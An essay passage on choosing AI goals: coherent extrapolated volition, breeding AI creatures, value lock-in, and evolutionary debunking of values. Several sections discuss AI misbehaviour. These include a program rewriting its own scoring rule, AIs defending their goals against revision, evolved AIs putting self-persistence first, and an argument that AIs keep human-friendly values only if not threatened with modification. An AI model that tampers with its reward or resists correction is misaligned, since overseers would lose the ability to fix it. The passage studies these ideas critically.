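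The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI would not intervene where people's wishes conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, predicts that nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the first and let people choose the second. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should visibly shut down rather than guess.

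The designers still need an exact rule for weighing wishes, and a reasonable-looking rule can fail badly. Under one proposal by Bostrom, people's representatives bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random decides everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with this, which is acknowledged on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to torment everyone else, and this would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, the random choice is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. That is worse than an empty future, so they would give the 1% the entire future in return for being left alone.

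Yudkowsky guesses that once the AI has found some coherent wishes, people would want it to provide emergency help and a few simple background rules (for example, people might no longer have to age), and otherwise let them run their own lives. But he describes CEV as a starting procedure meant mainly to determine what should come next, which could be a different procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. While writing the paper, he began to doubt that his rules about coherence belonged in the starting procedure, because requiring compromise could make a bad first version too hard to replace.

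### Directed evolution and the missing target

The first page of Yudkowsky's paper lists directed evolution among easy ways to wipe out the human species. He objects that directed evolution maintains no fixed target, whereas an AI that rewrites itself needs a goal that stays the same through every rewrite. Even if each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

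This is a good reason not to let a powerful AI improve itself by selection. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's and Kwa's plans, in which the breeding ends before the creatures get any power and the creatures may by then be able to protect their own goals. But during the breeding the engineers have at best a proxy for the values they hope to get, so the creatures may end up protecting different values.

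CEV also starts from evolved minds, because it extrapolates from what humans want. CEV and simulated evolution take their values from different histories of selection, and they differ in who can revise those values afterwards.

| | Simulated evolution | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Source of values | A new history of selection in a world that engineers design | Living people, shaped by natural selection and culture |
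| What engineers must specify | The world, how traits pass on, and a test for release | Whose minds to model, how to idealise them, and how to combine the results |
| What they can check beforehand | How the creatures behave in the simulation | How well the models predict real people, and perhaps the outcome |
| Who revises the values later | The creatures | Humanity, as the AI predicts it would |
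| What failure looks like | Capable creatures with alien or hidden aims | No agreement, a faulty definition of volition, or a cruel majority |
| Standards it could meet | Acceptance over a stated alternative, and reflective endorsement of some values | Reflective endorsement, and sameness with what idealised humans would choose |

The outcome of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is harder to check than it looks. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV machine, look at the future it would produce, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule the machine, they lose the benefit of having built it, but if they refuse to look, they could miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

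If the answer is no, the programmers can try another definition of volition, but he would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and with many more attempts they could keep going until they got a result they liked. By the same measure, simulators who release one civilisation in ten exert 3.3 bits of influence. Arbital adds that if a project went through a dozen definitions, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the puppies that don't growl may be keeping some that are aggressive but don't show it.

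### Extrapolating creatures that are not human

Engineers could also extrapolate the volition of the creatures they had bred. This might improve the scent-lovers considerably. If they persecuted a neighbouring clan because of a false belief about disease, more knowledge would end the persecution. If they were ashamed of their cruelty, the extrapolated creatures would be kinder. But extrapolation would probably not make them care less about scents, because that desire doesn't depend on a mistake, and more knowledge would just help them arrange scents better.

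The moral theory behind CEV implies that humans need not defer to the result. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that when a person calls something right, the word refers to what that person's present mind would want after more knowledge, argument and self-understanding. A pill that made you approve of murder would not make murder right, because the word would still refer to what you would want without the pill. Similarly, an AI that wants only paperclips is not trying to do what is right, so it has made no error that an argument could correct. Even if the scent-lovers would approve of their own aims after perfect reflection, humans would still have to reflect on those aims themselves before endorsing them.

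Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a more inclusive scheme, which would extrapolate the volition of every being that can feel, including humans, animals and digital minds. Few people would accept a CEV based only on the volition of men, or of the head of the company that built the AI, even if those included might turn out to be generous. Moret thinks animals have more reason to worry about being left out than the people excluded from such schemes, given how humans treat animals on factory farms.

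Arbital replies that if people would care about animals after reflection, CEV will already protect them. Including animals from the start could also produce strange results, such as a world in which animals rule over other suffering creatures. Moret expects victims' wishes not to suffer to outweigh wishes for such a world, even those of predators. But this depends on how the rule weighs wishes, which nobody has worked out.

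The number of creatures matters as well. An AI that had to satisfy whoever would exist after its actions could create vast numbers of easily pleased minds. Moret avoids this by counting only those who exist when the AI makes each decision, so that they decide which new minds to create. This rule restrains the AI, but not engineers who run a simulation before switching it on. If eight billion people and a trillion scent-lovers each had an equal vote, humans would have less than 1% of the total. Moret's scheme could spare simulated creatures a great deal of suffering, but it could also give them most of the control over the future.

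### Whose volition counts

Yudkowsky starts with all living people because, in his view, programmers have no special right to decide for everyone. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists building a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He could not persuade them to adopt his values, but he might persuade them to consult all of humanity, and he thinks they would advise him to do the same. Each side could accept the procedure while expecting it to prove the other side wrong.

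Giving equal weight to everyone alive is a less obvious choice. Arbital defends it as a simple boundary that includes everyone who can object now, as well as infants and isolated tribes, who will be present in the future. It leaves out the dead, who cannot object and whom the living can decide to include later. A commenter on the page replies that a rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, and someone with many children might want votes for future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The choice of whom to include therefore looks like a political settlement that the designers have to make before any extrapolation begins.

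A majority might also turn out to be cruel after reflection. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people would vote to let anyone create conscious beings on their own computer and torture them, because this would not harm the voters. He calls this a real possibility but does not want programmers to forbid it in advance, because he thinks programmers who write in their own list of rights are taking over the world. He would still let the programmers switch the AI off.

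Arbital goes further and suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If they reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. This would probably prevent the torture, but it would also give the people who built the AI a veto over everyone else, the kind of privilege that CEV was meant to avoid.

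### Whether reflection leads to one place

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's wishes to converge. One is that many disagreements come from different factual beliefs, poor reasoning or impulses people would rather not have. Another is that hatreds cancel each other out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone and so wanted compatible things. This shows that universal love would make wishes agree, but not that reflection leads most people to universal love.

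Some critics reject the search for a common volition altogether. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV assumes we can discover something true and deep beneath our disagreements. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. It goes too far in reading the story about the terrorists as one in which they and an atheist discover that they share a single volition, since in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on the procedure. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, aiming for human flourishing without assuming that it can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

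CEV can work despite a lot of disagreement, since it needs agreement only on the matters where the AI acts. Yudkowsky also accepts that humanity may turn out to have no coherent extrapolated volition, in which case the project should stop. But people who had hoped to use CEV would then still need another way to choose the AI's goals, possibly while less careful projects were nearly as far along.

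The answer may also depend on the order in which people reflect. Someone who learns about factory farms before studying arguments for property rights may end up with different convictions from someone who does it the other way round, even if both end up knowing the same things. Yudkowsky grants that a Fred with a slightly different future would design a different AI, and that different starting procedures may lead to different final ones. He doesn't mind this as long as the outcomes are all good places to live. But someone has to judge which outcomes are good, and we can't leave that to an idealised self if we don't yet know which idealised self to consult.

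*On the limits of idealized values* groups such difficulties under circularity, because choosing how to idealise a person already requires some values; indeterminacy, because different idealisations may disagree; and passivity, because people who defer to an idealised self may neglect to decide for themselves what to become. The essay concludes that, without strong assumptions about the facts, idealisation cannot provide an authoritative standard of value. This weakens the claim that CEV finds what humanity really wants, though CEV could still be a fair way to make a decision.

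### Whether people would accept the answer

Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thinks people of the past should not have had a veto over that future, and that we may be making similar mistakes.

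Roman Yampolskiy objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would require rewiring or replacing present-day humans. He argues that the extrapolation would produce the values of a far-removed version of humanity, which people today would not accept. Moret answers that the AI changes only its models of people, and that well-informed versions of people would have no reason to want everyone dead or rewired. That is a fair answer to the worry about replacement, but people would still have to live with decisions they might find appalling.

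Whether people could reflectively endorse the AI's goals depends on how far it extrapolates their wishes. They could endorse wishes extrapolated a short distance immediately, and those extrapolated a medium distance after enough education, but they could never endorse wishes they find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would want a comprehensible reason before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition. An AI that acted on such a volition without that reason might satisfy an idealised humanity but fail to win the reflective endorsement of any actual person.

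### No known way to calculate it

Nobody knows how to compute CEV. Terms such as "knew more" are full of value judgements, and Arbital expects that an AI would have to learn what people mean by their instructions before it could be told to carry out CEV. Arbital considers this much too hard for a first attempt at a superintelligence. It recommends that the first one do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and says people could agree in advance to try CEV next.

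The calculation also raises a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. The AI would then be creating and discarding people to consult them. Yudkowsky hopes that cruder models would be enough, because a population can be easier to predict than an individual. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on something. But he worries that a ban on conscious models could bias the answers, especially to the question of which models are conscious.

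*Position* (2026) proposes avoiding the full calculation by requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. Developers can already test some of these against the world. The requirements would also override CEV in some cases, for example by forbidding a kind lie that idealised humanity approved of. They are easier to apply than CEV, but they leave open most of what an AI should aim for.

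### Evolutionary psychology as a substitute

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay presented as an alternative to CEV, would have the AI study human values scientifically. It defines them as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave humans as a social species, which an AI could investigate as biologists investigate any other adaptation. They include fairness and honesty, as well as a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F (24°C). They form only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves many others unranked. Killing everyone ranks very low, for example, but many different utility functions are compatible with the rest. The essay admits that much of evolutionary psychology today consists of plausible stories, so it offers a definition of what the AI should study and says the research will probably take a long time.

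A commenter objected that human values also include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that an AI with these values might well kill us. The author replied that the AI should serve human values without having all of them itself. For example, it should respect people's wish to stay alive without wanting to stay alive itself. This reply works well for self-preservation but poorly for dominance, because helping someone dominate others is harmful even if the helper has no such ambition. On tribalism, the author thought it sensible to treat the whole species as the tribe in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons. The commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now.

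The author's answer about tribes appeals to what people would conclude if they thought about it, which is how CEV works. The same thing happens with food. An AI that had learned everything about our taste for sugar and fat would still have to ask whether to satisfy the taste or protect our health, and the essay says that it should then consider what we would want if we knew more and were more the people we wished to be. Another commenter called the proposal continuous with CEV, and the author largely agreed. Evolutionary psychology could give CEV a better description of the minds it starts from, but it cannot say which parts of them to keep. (Whether the evolutionary origin of a value is a reason to doubt it is a separate question.)

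The essay also argues against evolving AIs, because evolution does not produce creatures that care only about the welfare of an unrelated species. If engineers bred AIs with a place of their own in the real world, the AIs would look after themselves. Humans would have to choose between allying with creatures that might be much more capable than they are and fighting them. On this view, an evolved AI could at best be an acceptable successor or ally, and would never simply serve human wishes.

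### Whether the goals would last

Endorsing an AI's goals at a handover is not much use if the goals change afterwards. Menezes thinks that designed goals and evolved goals would both fail to last, for different reasons. In Menezes's example of a designed goal, a program solves a sliding-block puzzle. It scores 100 points for putting the blocks in order, minus one for each move, so the best possible score for a puzzle that needs two moves is 98. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position is worth infinity, it will do that and stop working on the puzzle, because no solution can score higher. Menezes concludes that any designed superintelligence will eventually become inert in this way, because it can by definition defeat whatever protection humans put around its utility function.

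An evolved superintelligence would not become inert, since selection removes agents that stop looking after themselves. But Menezes expects that its drive to persist would override all its other concerns. Better protection for a designed AI could even be dangerous, because the AI would have more time to start its own evolutionary process before becoming inert.

The puzzle argument works only if the program compares the scores it would have after a rewrite. If it instead judges every option by its present rule, and the rewrite counts as one move, then rewriting would leave the puzzle unsolved and score −1, while solving the puzzle would still score 98. Such an AI would defend its utility function. Yudkowsky worried about this, which is one reason he wanted a goal that could revise itself. The claim about evolved AIs is also too strong. Selection does remove agents that fail to persist, but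 it also gave mice hunger, and it could leave an AI with many wants besides persistence.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions run by AI could preserve almost any goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The first step is to store the goal without errors, perhaps as a whole mind that can judge new situations. If an institution keeps three copies, and each has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, the chance that two or more are damaged is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged falls to about 0.001%. These figures assume that the copies are damaged independently, so the institution also has to keep them far enough apart that a single disaster can't destroy them all.

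Copying does not stop an AI from changing its mind as it learns, so the institution can run a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, or run several, give them the arguments in different orders and have them compare their conclusions. It can also frequently reset AIs that do routine work, and have less experienced copies supervise the others. Forethought is confident about storing information and somewhat less sure about preventing every kind of drift. It also assumes that people can align AI of roughly human ability.

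Competition is another threat, because groups whose goals help them grow may displace the rest. Suppose one AI grows by 10% a year, and another grows by 9% because it spends some of its resources on human welfare. If they start equal, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century and about 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. Forethought's answer is an institution so dominant that no rival can threaten it, which would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up. It also suggests that AIs with different goals may be equally good at gathering resources, in which case selection would barely favor one over another. That is plausible for AIs that save everything for the distant future, but less so for one that has to keep people fed and free in the meantime.

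An institution that blocks every change could also block the moral growth that CEV is supposed to allow. Forethought notes that halting progress in philosophy is one way to prevent drift. It would prefer an institution that allows change only from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. CEV fits that description fairly well, because it changes when people's considered wishes change. Evolved creatures could set up a similar institution, but it would rely on their own votes and reflection, and the same techniques would protect a love of scents as reliably as a concern for human freedom.

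## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

Humans also got many of their values from selection, which kept whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. Some philosophers think that learning this gives people a reason to drop some of their own values. If so, it would count against the values of bred creatures too. These philosophers argue that a belief about value loses its support if selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. This is called an evolutionary debunking argument.

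Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Both tendencies plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce. Yet most people who think about it want to keep the first and get rid of the second. A good account of when an evolutionary origin discredits a value should either justify that difference or show that it is a mistake.

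### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists hold that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful reflection.

Street's first premise is that selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon die out. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, help their families, return favours and avoid those who have hurt them. Street thinks selection shaped older, wordless urges, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these urges influenced people's judgements once they could talk and reflect. She doesn't claim that genes determine opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often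 feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and women might not hold it against them.

Street admits that the details of her evolutionary account are speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses behind her argument. But she needs only the outline of that account, which is hard to deny for parental care, though easier to dispute for particular moral rules.

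Her second premise is that realists must say how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could reach the truth only by luck, so most of our value judgements are probably false. A realist could reply that reflection corrects the errors. Street answers that people can test a value judgement only against their other value judgements. If all of these judgements came from an influence unrelated to the truth, the ones used for testing are as suspect as the ones being tested.

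The realist can answer instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the truth about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that value judgements spread because they linked situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It is much less clear how an animal would benefit from noticing a moral truth than from noticing a fire, since a moral truth can't physically harm it. Parents who felt they should care for their children left more surviving children, and adding that they really should have cared for them explains nothing further. The realist's hypothesis has even more trouble with hostility to outsiders, because it is strange that selection for perceiving moral truths would also produce a strong tendency that many people now consider wrong. On Street's account, the tendency spread because it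 directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it.

Street argues that neither answer is acceptable and concludes that realism is false. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), Artiga defends the second answer and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But even a successful defence would apply only to values that selection favoured because they were true, and hostility to outsiders is unlikely to be one of them.

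### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Selim Berker's lecture notes, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), set out his argument in stages. In the first, our ancestors evolved to help relatives. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours such help when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper. For a parent and child *r* is ½, so the benefit to the child must be more than twice the cost to the parent. For an unrelated stranger *r* is about 0, so the helper must benefit in some other way. In the second stage, people evolved to help those who would help them back, and to be hostile to anyone who took help without returning it.

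A desire to help could have produced this behaviour, but desires weaken when people are tired or distracted. Joyce thinks that selection therefore gave humans a disposition to believe that they are morally required to help, whatever they happen to want. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People evolved to make moral judgements because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.
2. It would have helped them even if the judgements had not been true.
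3. So people would have evolved to make these judgements even if they were not true.
4. So people make them irrespective of their truth, and the judgements are unjustified.

The second step is essential because usefulness alone doesn't discredit a belief. Suppose someone sees three wolves enter a thicket and two leave. Believing that one is left helps them only because one *is* left, so evolution gives us no reason to doubt arithmetic. Joyce compares moral beliefs to those of a paranoid man who would think Sally was out to get him whatever she did. Sally may be out to get him, but his belief isn't evidence that she is.

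Joyce also argues that moral judgements are probably false. He needs a separate reason to think that moral demands are unlikely to exist to support this claim, and Berker points out that if he has one, he doesn't need the evolutionary explanation.

### The replies and the two test cases

A common objection is that debunkers confuse a belief's origin with its truth. Dale and Saad adapt an example from Joyce in which you learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true (one species is native there), but you would need another reason to hold it. The objection therefore works against anyone who says that an evolved value must be false, but not against Joyce's main argument. It also applies equally to both test cases, since an evolutionary origin proves neither that hostility is wrong nor that parental duty is an illusion.

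Lillehammer (2003), in *Debunking morality*, distinguishes three ways in which discoveries about morality could undermine moral judgements. One is to show that the judgements rest on ignorance or false belief. People's actual reasoning differs in this respect between hostility to outsiders, which often rests on such errors, and parents' love for their children, which rarely does. The scent-lovers' hostility would rest on one if they persecuted a clan over a false belief about disease.

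David Enoch, a realist, looks for a third factor that connects evolved beliefs with moral truths. He supposes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection for beliefs that promoted survival pushed people towards beliefs that promote something good, and such beliefs will often be true. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, also starts from a claim about value, but argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already faced.

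Enoch's account supports care for one's children, which helps them survive. Hostility to outsiders helped some people survive at the expense of others, so the account counts against it only if outsiders' survival matters too. Someone who thinks only their own group matters could use the same argument to defend hostility. Selection would also have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch could reply that we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes either, which is a fair answer to a general sceptic. But the scent-lovers could defend their values in the same way, by starting from the claim that well-arranged scents are good.

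Other philosophers debunk some values and spare the rest. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Selection is unlikely to favour helping all strangers equally, so that concern must have another source, perhaps reason. This approach discredits hostility to outsiders, but it also threatens the belief that parents owe more to their own children, which Hamilton's rule explains just as well. An impartial person could still approve of parental love because children do badly without it. But impartial concern also relies on beliefs about what is good for people, and these remain open to debunking because evolution easily explains why we think that pain is bad and survival is good.

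Street's own solution is constructivism, which holds that a claim about what you have reason to do is true if you would still accept it after testing your judgements against one another until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). Selection gave us our starting values, and truth about value depends on how well they survive this scrutiny. For most people, love of their children would survive easily, while hostility to outsiders would conflict with their beliefs about fairness. But Street's test uses each person's own values. If someone cares above all about conquest, and their other values fit with that, their hostility may survive too, in which case Street would have to say that they are making no mistake.

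All these arguments are about beliefs, such as the belief that parents owe their children special care. A parent's wish for a child to be happy isn't the kind of thing that can be true or false. Even if Joyce convinced a mother that she has no special duty to her child, she might love the child just as much as before. When an evolved value is a lasting preference, we therefore need a test that doesn't depend on truth.

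### Korsgaard's test for a motive

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on us, especially when it demands a sacrifice. She considers Bernard Mandeville's ironic suggestion that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. This might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices began, but people who believed it would no longer feel committed to them. An origin can thus discredit a value without showing that any belief is false.

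Korsgaard describes one answer, reflective endorsement, which she traces to philosophers such as David Hume and John Stuart Mill. We first explain why human nature leads us to feel bound by morality, and then ask whether, all things considered, we have reason to accept its claims. The reasons are practical and show that morality is good for us. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, Korsgaard says that Immanuel Kant applied a similar test to every impulse a person might act on. Her own view, which develops Kant's, is that people have a kind of authority over themselves because they can step back from their impulses, and that moral claims bind them because they are prepared to make those claims on themselves.

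A mother can apply this test to her love for her children. Learning about Hamilton's rule takes away none of her reasons for loving them, because she never loved them in order to spread her genes. Mandeville's story is different because it reveals that someone has been manipulating her. She also considers the effects of her love, which makes her children's lives much better but might tempt her to give her son a job that someone else deserves. She can endorse the love and still refuse to act on it when hiring.

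Hostility to outsiders does worse on this test. Someone who learns where it came from can no longer excuse it by assuming that outsiders must have done something to deserve it, and its effects include persecution and war. Most people would rather not have the impulse, even if they still feel it. For them, the test justifies treating the two cases differently, but like Street's, it might not persuade someone who is proud of their hostility.

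### Judging a different creature

Even if the scent-lovers' values passed this test when judged by those same values, humans would have to apply it again with human values, which are also products of selection. If realism is true and Street's argument is sound, this is a serious problem, because there is a right answer about the scent gardens and humans have no reliable way to find it. If constructivism is true, human reflection can produce a good answer, but only about what humans have reason to do.

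Arbital's theory of the word "right" has the same consequence. It ties the word's meaning to the speaker's own mind, and Street counts theories of this form as antirealist. If humans and another species each fix the meaning of "good" by their own attitudes, then neither is wrong when they seem to disagree, because they are talking about different things. Street suggests that an alien with completely different values could accept her theory of value for the same reasons she does. The engineers and the scent-lovers might likewise agree about what values are and where they come from, and still have to negotiate over a continent.

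Humans can still be glad that the scent gardens exist without sharing the taste for them. This judgement relies on human values, but it isn't a claim about an independent truth, so the evolutionary origin of those values is not in itself an objection to it.

Street's discussion of pain shows that judging the creatures well requires knowing how things feel to them. She imagines a patient who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. The patient still has reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but the sensation is no longer one of them. Similarly, engineers who saw creatures burning themselves could not assume that the creatures were suffering. They would have to find out whether the creatures wanted the sensation to stop.

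The two test cases also suggest where human judgement is likely to go wrong. Bred creatures are extreme outsiders, so people may find their values repulsive only because those values are unfamiliar. But if the creatures have large eyes and call the engineers their parents, the engineers may feel a protective love that makes them too generous. Before accepting or rejecting the creatures, the engineers should ask whether their verdict would change if the creatures looked and sounded different. Debunking is more useful for checking particular judgements like these than for discrediting human values as a whole.

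### Debunking and the alignment of AI

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments make it harder to align an AI with good values, starting with the question of which values are good. If evolution has made all our values hopelessly mistaken, we can't even make a reasonable guess. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, doesn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. A narrower argument that discredits the belief that humans matter more than other beings may also leave us not knowing how to weigh our interests against those of AIs.

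Debunking arguments also constrain attempts to guide AI by human preferences. An AI that follows what people would want if they were better informed has to predict how they would react to learning where their values came from. Engineers who combine many people's preferences must decide whose to include. If people want to exclude digital minds only because of a bias that evolved for dealing with other humans, that is a reason to include them. Beliefs about which procedures are fair may also have evolved, so they may be open to debunking too.

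Debunking arguments could also make it harder to keep an AI aligned. An AI that first meets them after its release might change its values in ways nobody tested. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments from it, since the premises are scattered throughout human writing. A capable AI might also notice that they were missing and infer that they must be convincing. Developers could train it to accept only good debunking arguments, but an AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribalism, for example, might also reject people's special concern for friends and family, which Dale and Saad think may be warranted. It might also seek out arguments against values it wanted to lose, or ask why it should trust values that humans chose for it.

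They recommend that AIs err on the side of changing their values too little, because an unwise change could make a safe and powerful AI dangerous, while a missed improvement can be made later. To that end, they propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks. The members can affect the world only by voting, and the parliament acts only when a large majority or all of them agree. In a toy example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian (who judges acts by their consequences for welfare), a deontologist (who believes in duties that consequences don't override) and a defender of common-sense morality. They read a debunking argument against the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a human for a small increase in their budget, and a single vote against prevents the killing. The human is imaginary, but they don't know that.

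How well the proposal works depends on how independently the members think. If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members, and their mistakes are independent, it will persuade all three only 0.1% of the time. If they share the same weaknesses, the figure could be close to 10%. Three copies of one model probably share many weaknesses. To reduce this risk, Dale and Saad suggest using different designs and training data, and perhaps preventing the members from talking to each other. They also acknowledge that the parliament suits only decisions where it is safe to do nothing, which excludes driving on a motorway. Deadlock can also be morally harmful, because if the existing rules mistreat digital minds, one prejudiced member can keep those rules in place.

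### Whether separate evolutions would agree

Humans would find it much easier to endorse the values of bred creatures if evolution tended to give all social species similar moralities. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers this as one way an AI could come to share human values without being forced to. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because both had to move through water, and Sekatskaya argues that intelligent social beings may likewise adopt similar norms because they all need to cooperate. For example, a group whose members freely killed each other would probably die out, so most social species should evolve a rule against it.

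This is a reasonable argument for some moral rules, but it supports both test cases. If similar conditions reliably produce care for the young and peace within the group, they may also reliably produce hostility to outsiders, and to a society of bred creatures, we would be the outsiders. Even the first case is uncertain, since lions live in groups and males still kill cubs that aren't their own. Sekatskaya makes the argument conditional on AIs evolving in a way relevantly similar to humans and living in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone. The second condition might fail once the creatures no longer needed us.

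She replies with the example of a "Psychopathy Pill", which would stop people caring about babies. Decent people would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about babies now. In the same way, an AI that really identified with human-friendly values would choose not to delete them, even if it could do more without them. She thinks this will happen only if AIs have rights and people stop threatening to modify them. But the example doesn't show which values an AI will have, since a scent-lover would also refuse a pill that made it indifferent to scents.

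Convergence also would not prove that the shared values were true, since, as Joyce would point out, two species could evolve the same useful illusion. But it would make shared values more likely and help with reflective endorsement, because humans and creatures who started with similar values would have more in common to reason from.

To establish convergence, researchers would need evidence from lineages that didn't inherit their values from a common source. Chimpanzees who return favours are weak evidence, because they and humans may have inherited the tendency from the same ancestor. Language models are even weaker evidence, because they learn from human writing, which Sekatskaya counts as one way an AI could acquire our morality. The best evidence would come from many separate simulations with different starting conditions. Researchers would have to observe how the simulated creatures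 treat strangers and weaker groups, including when they could gain from cruelty without being found out.

They would also need many runs. If 20 independent simulations all produced kindness to outsiders, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). They would need about 300 successes in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and the result would apply only to worlds like the ones they simulated.

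## Mathematical models of what selection can guarantee

Mathematical models can partly make up for the limits of repeated simulations. Their results follow from stated assumptions, so engineers can check whether those assumptions hold in the world they are planning.

### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price set out to rederive William Hamilton's results on help between relatives and arrived at an equation that applies to any selection process:

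*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

*z* is how much of some trait an individual has, such as concern for strangers, and *w* is its fitness, meaning its number of offspring. A bar marks the average over the population, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if neither holds. The last term, E(*w* Δ*z*), covers differences between parents and offspring, whether from mutation, learning or imperfect copying. For each parent, Δ*z* is how far its offspring differ from it on average. This is multiplied by the parent's number of offspring, then averaged over all parents.

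We can check this with the sweet-tooth example. Let *z* be 1 for creatures with a sweet tooth and 0 for the rest. At the start, 10% had a sweet tooth and left three offspring each, while the rest left two, so average fitness was 2.1. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z*, which is 0.3, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.21. Dividing the resulting 0.09 by 2.1 gives a rise of about 4 percentage points, from 10% to 14%, which matches a direct count of the offspring. If a tenth of the offspring of sweet-toothed parents were born without a sweet tooth, the last term would be −0.03, and the share would rise only to 13%.

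The Price equation always holds because it follows from the definitions of its terms. For the same reason, it predicts very little by itself. To make a prediction, someone has to supply the fitnesses, which can change as soon as the population does. But the equation does show that selection can change a trait's average only through the trait's covariance with fitness.

Suppose that half of 1,000 creatures would treat simulated minds kindly if they had power over any, but none ever does, so this kindness doesn't affect how many offspring they leave. Some creatures will still have more offspring than others by chance, so the share of kind creatures changes at random, typically by one or two percentage points a generation if the population stays the same size. Biologists call this drift. It ends when every creature has the trait or none does, and here the two outcomes are equally likely. If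 the kindness began with a single mutant, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of spreading to the whole population.

Mutation can erode kindness when selection does nothing to restore it. If 1% of the offspring of kind parents lose the trait each generation and no others gain it, only about 5% of the original share will remain after 300 generations.

A value with no effect of its own on fitness can still spread if it is linked to a trait that increases fitness. For example, the same disposition might make a creature both attentive to its young and kind to simulated minds. Kwa hopes for roughly this kind of link when he suggests breeding creatures for wide sympathies. But a mutation that removed the kindness and left the parental care intact would not reduce its carrier's fitness, so the kindness could disappear. Engineers who want a value to last therefore need a world where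 acting on it increases fitness.

### How economists model evolving preferences

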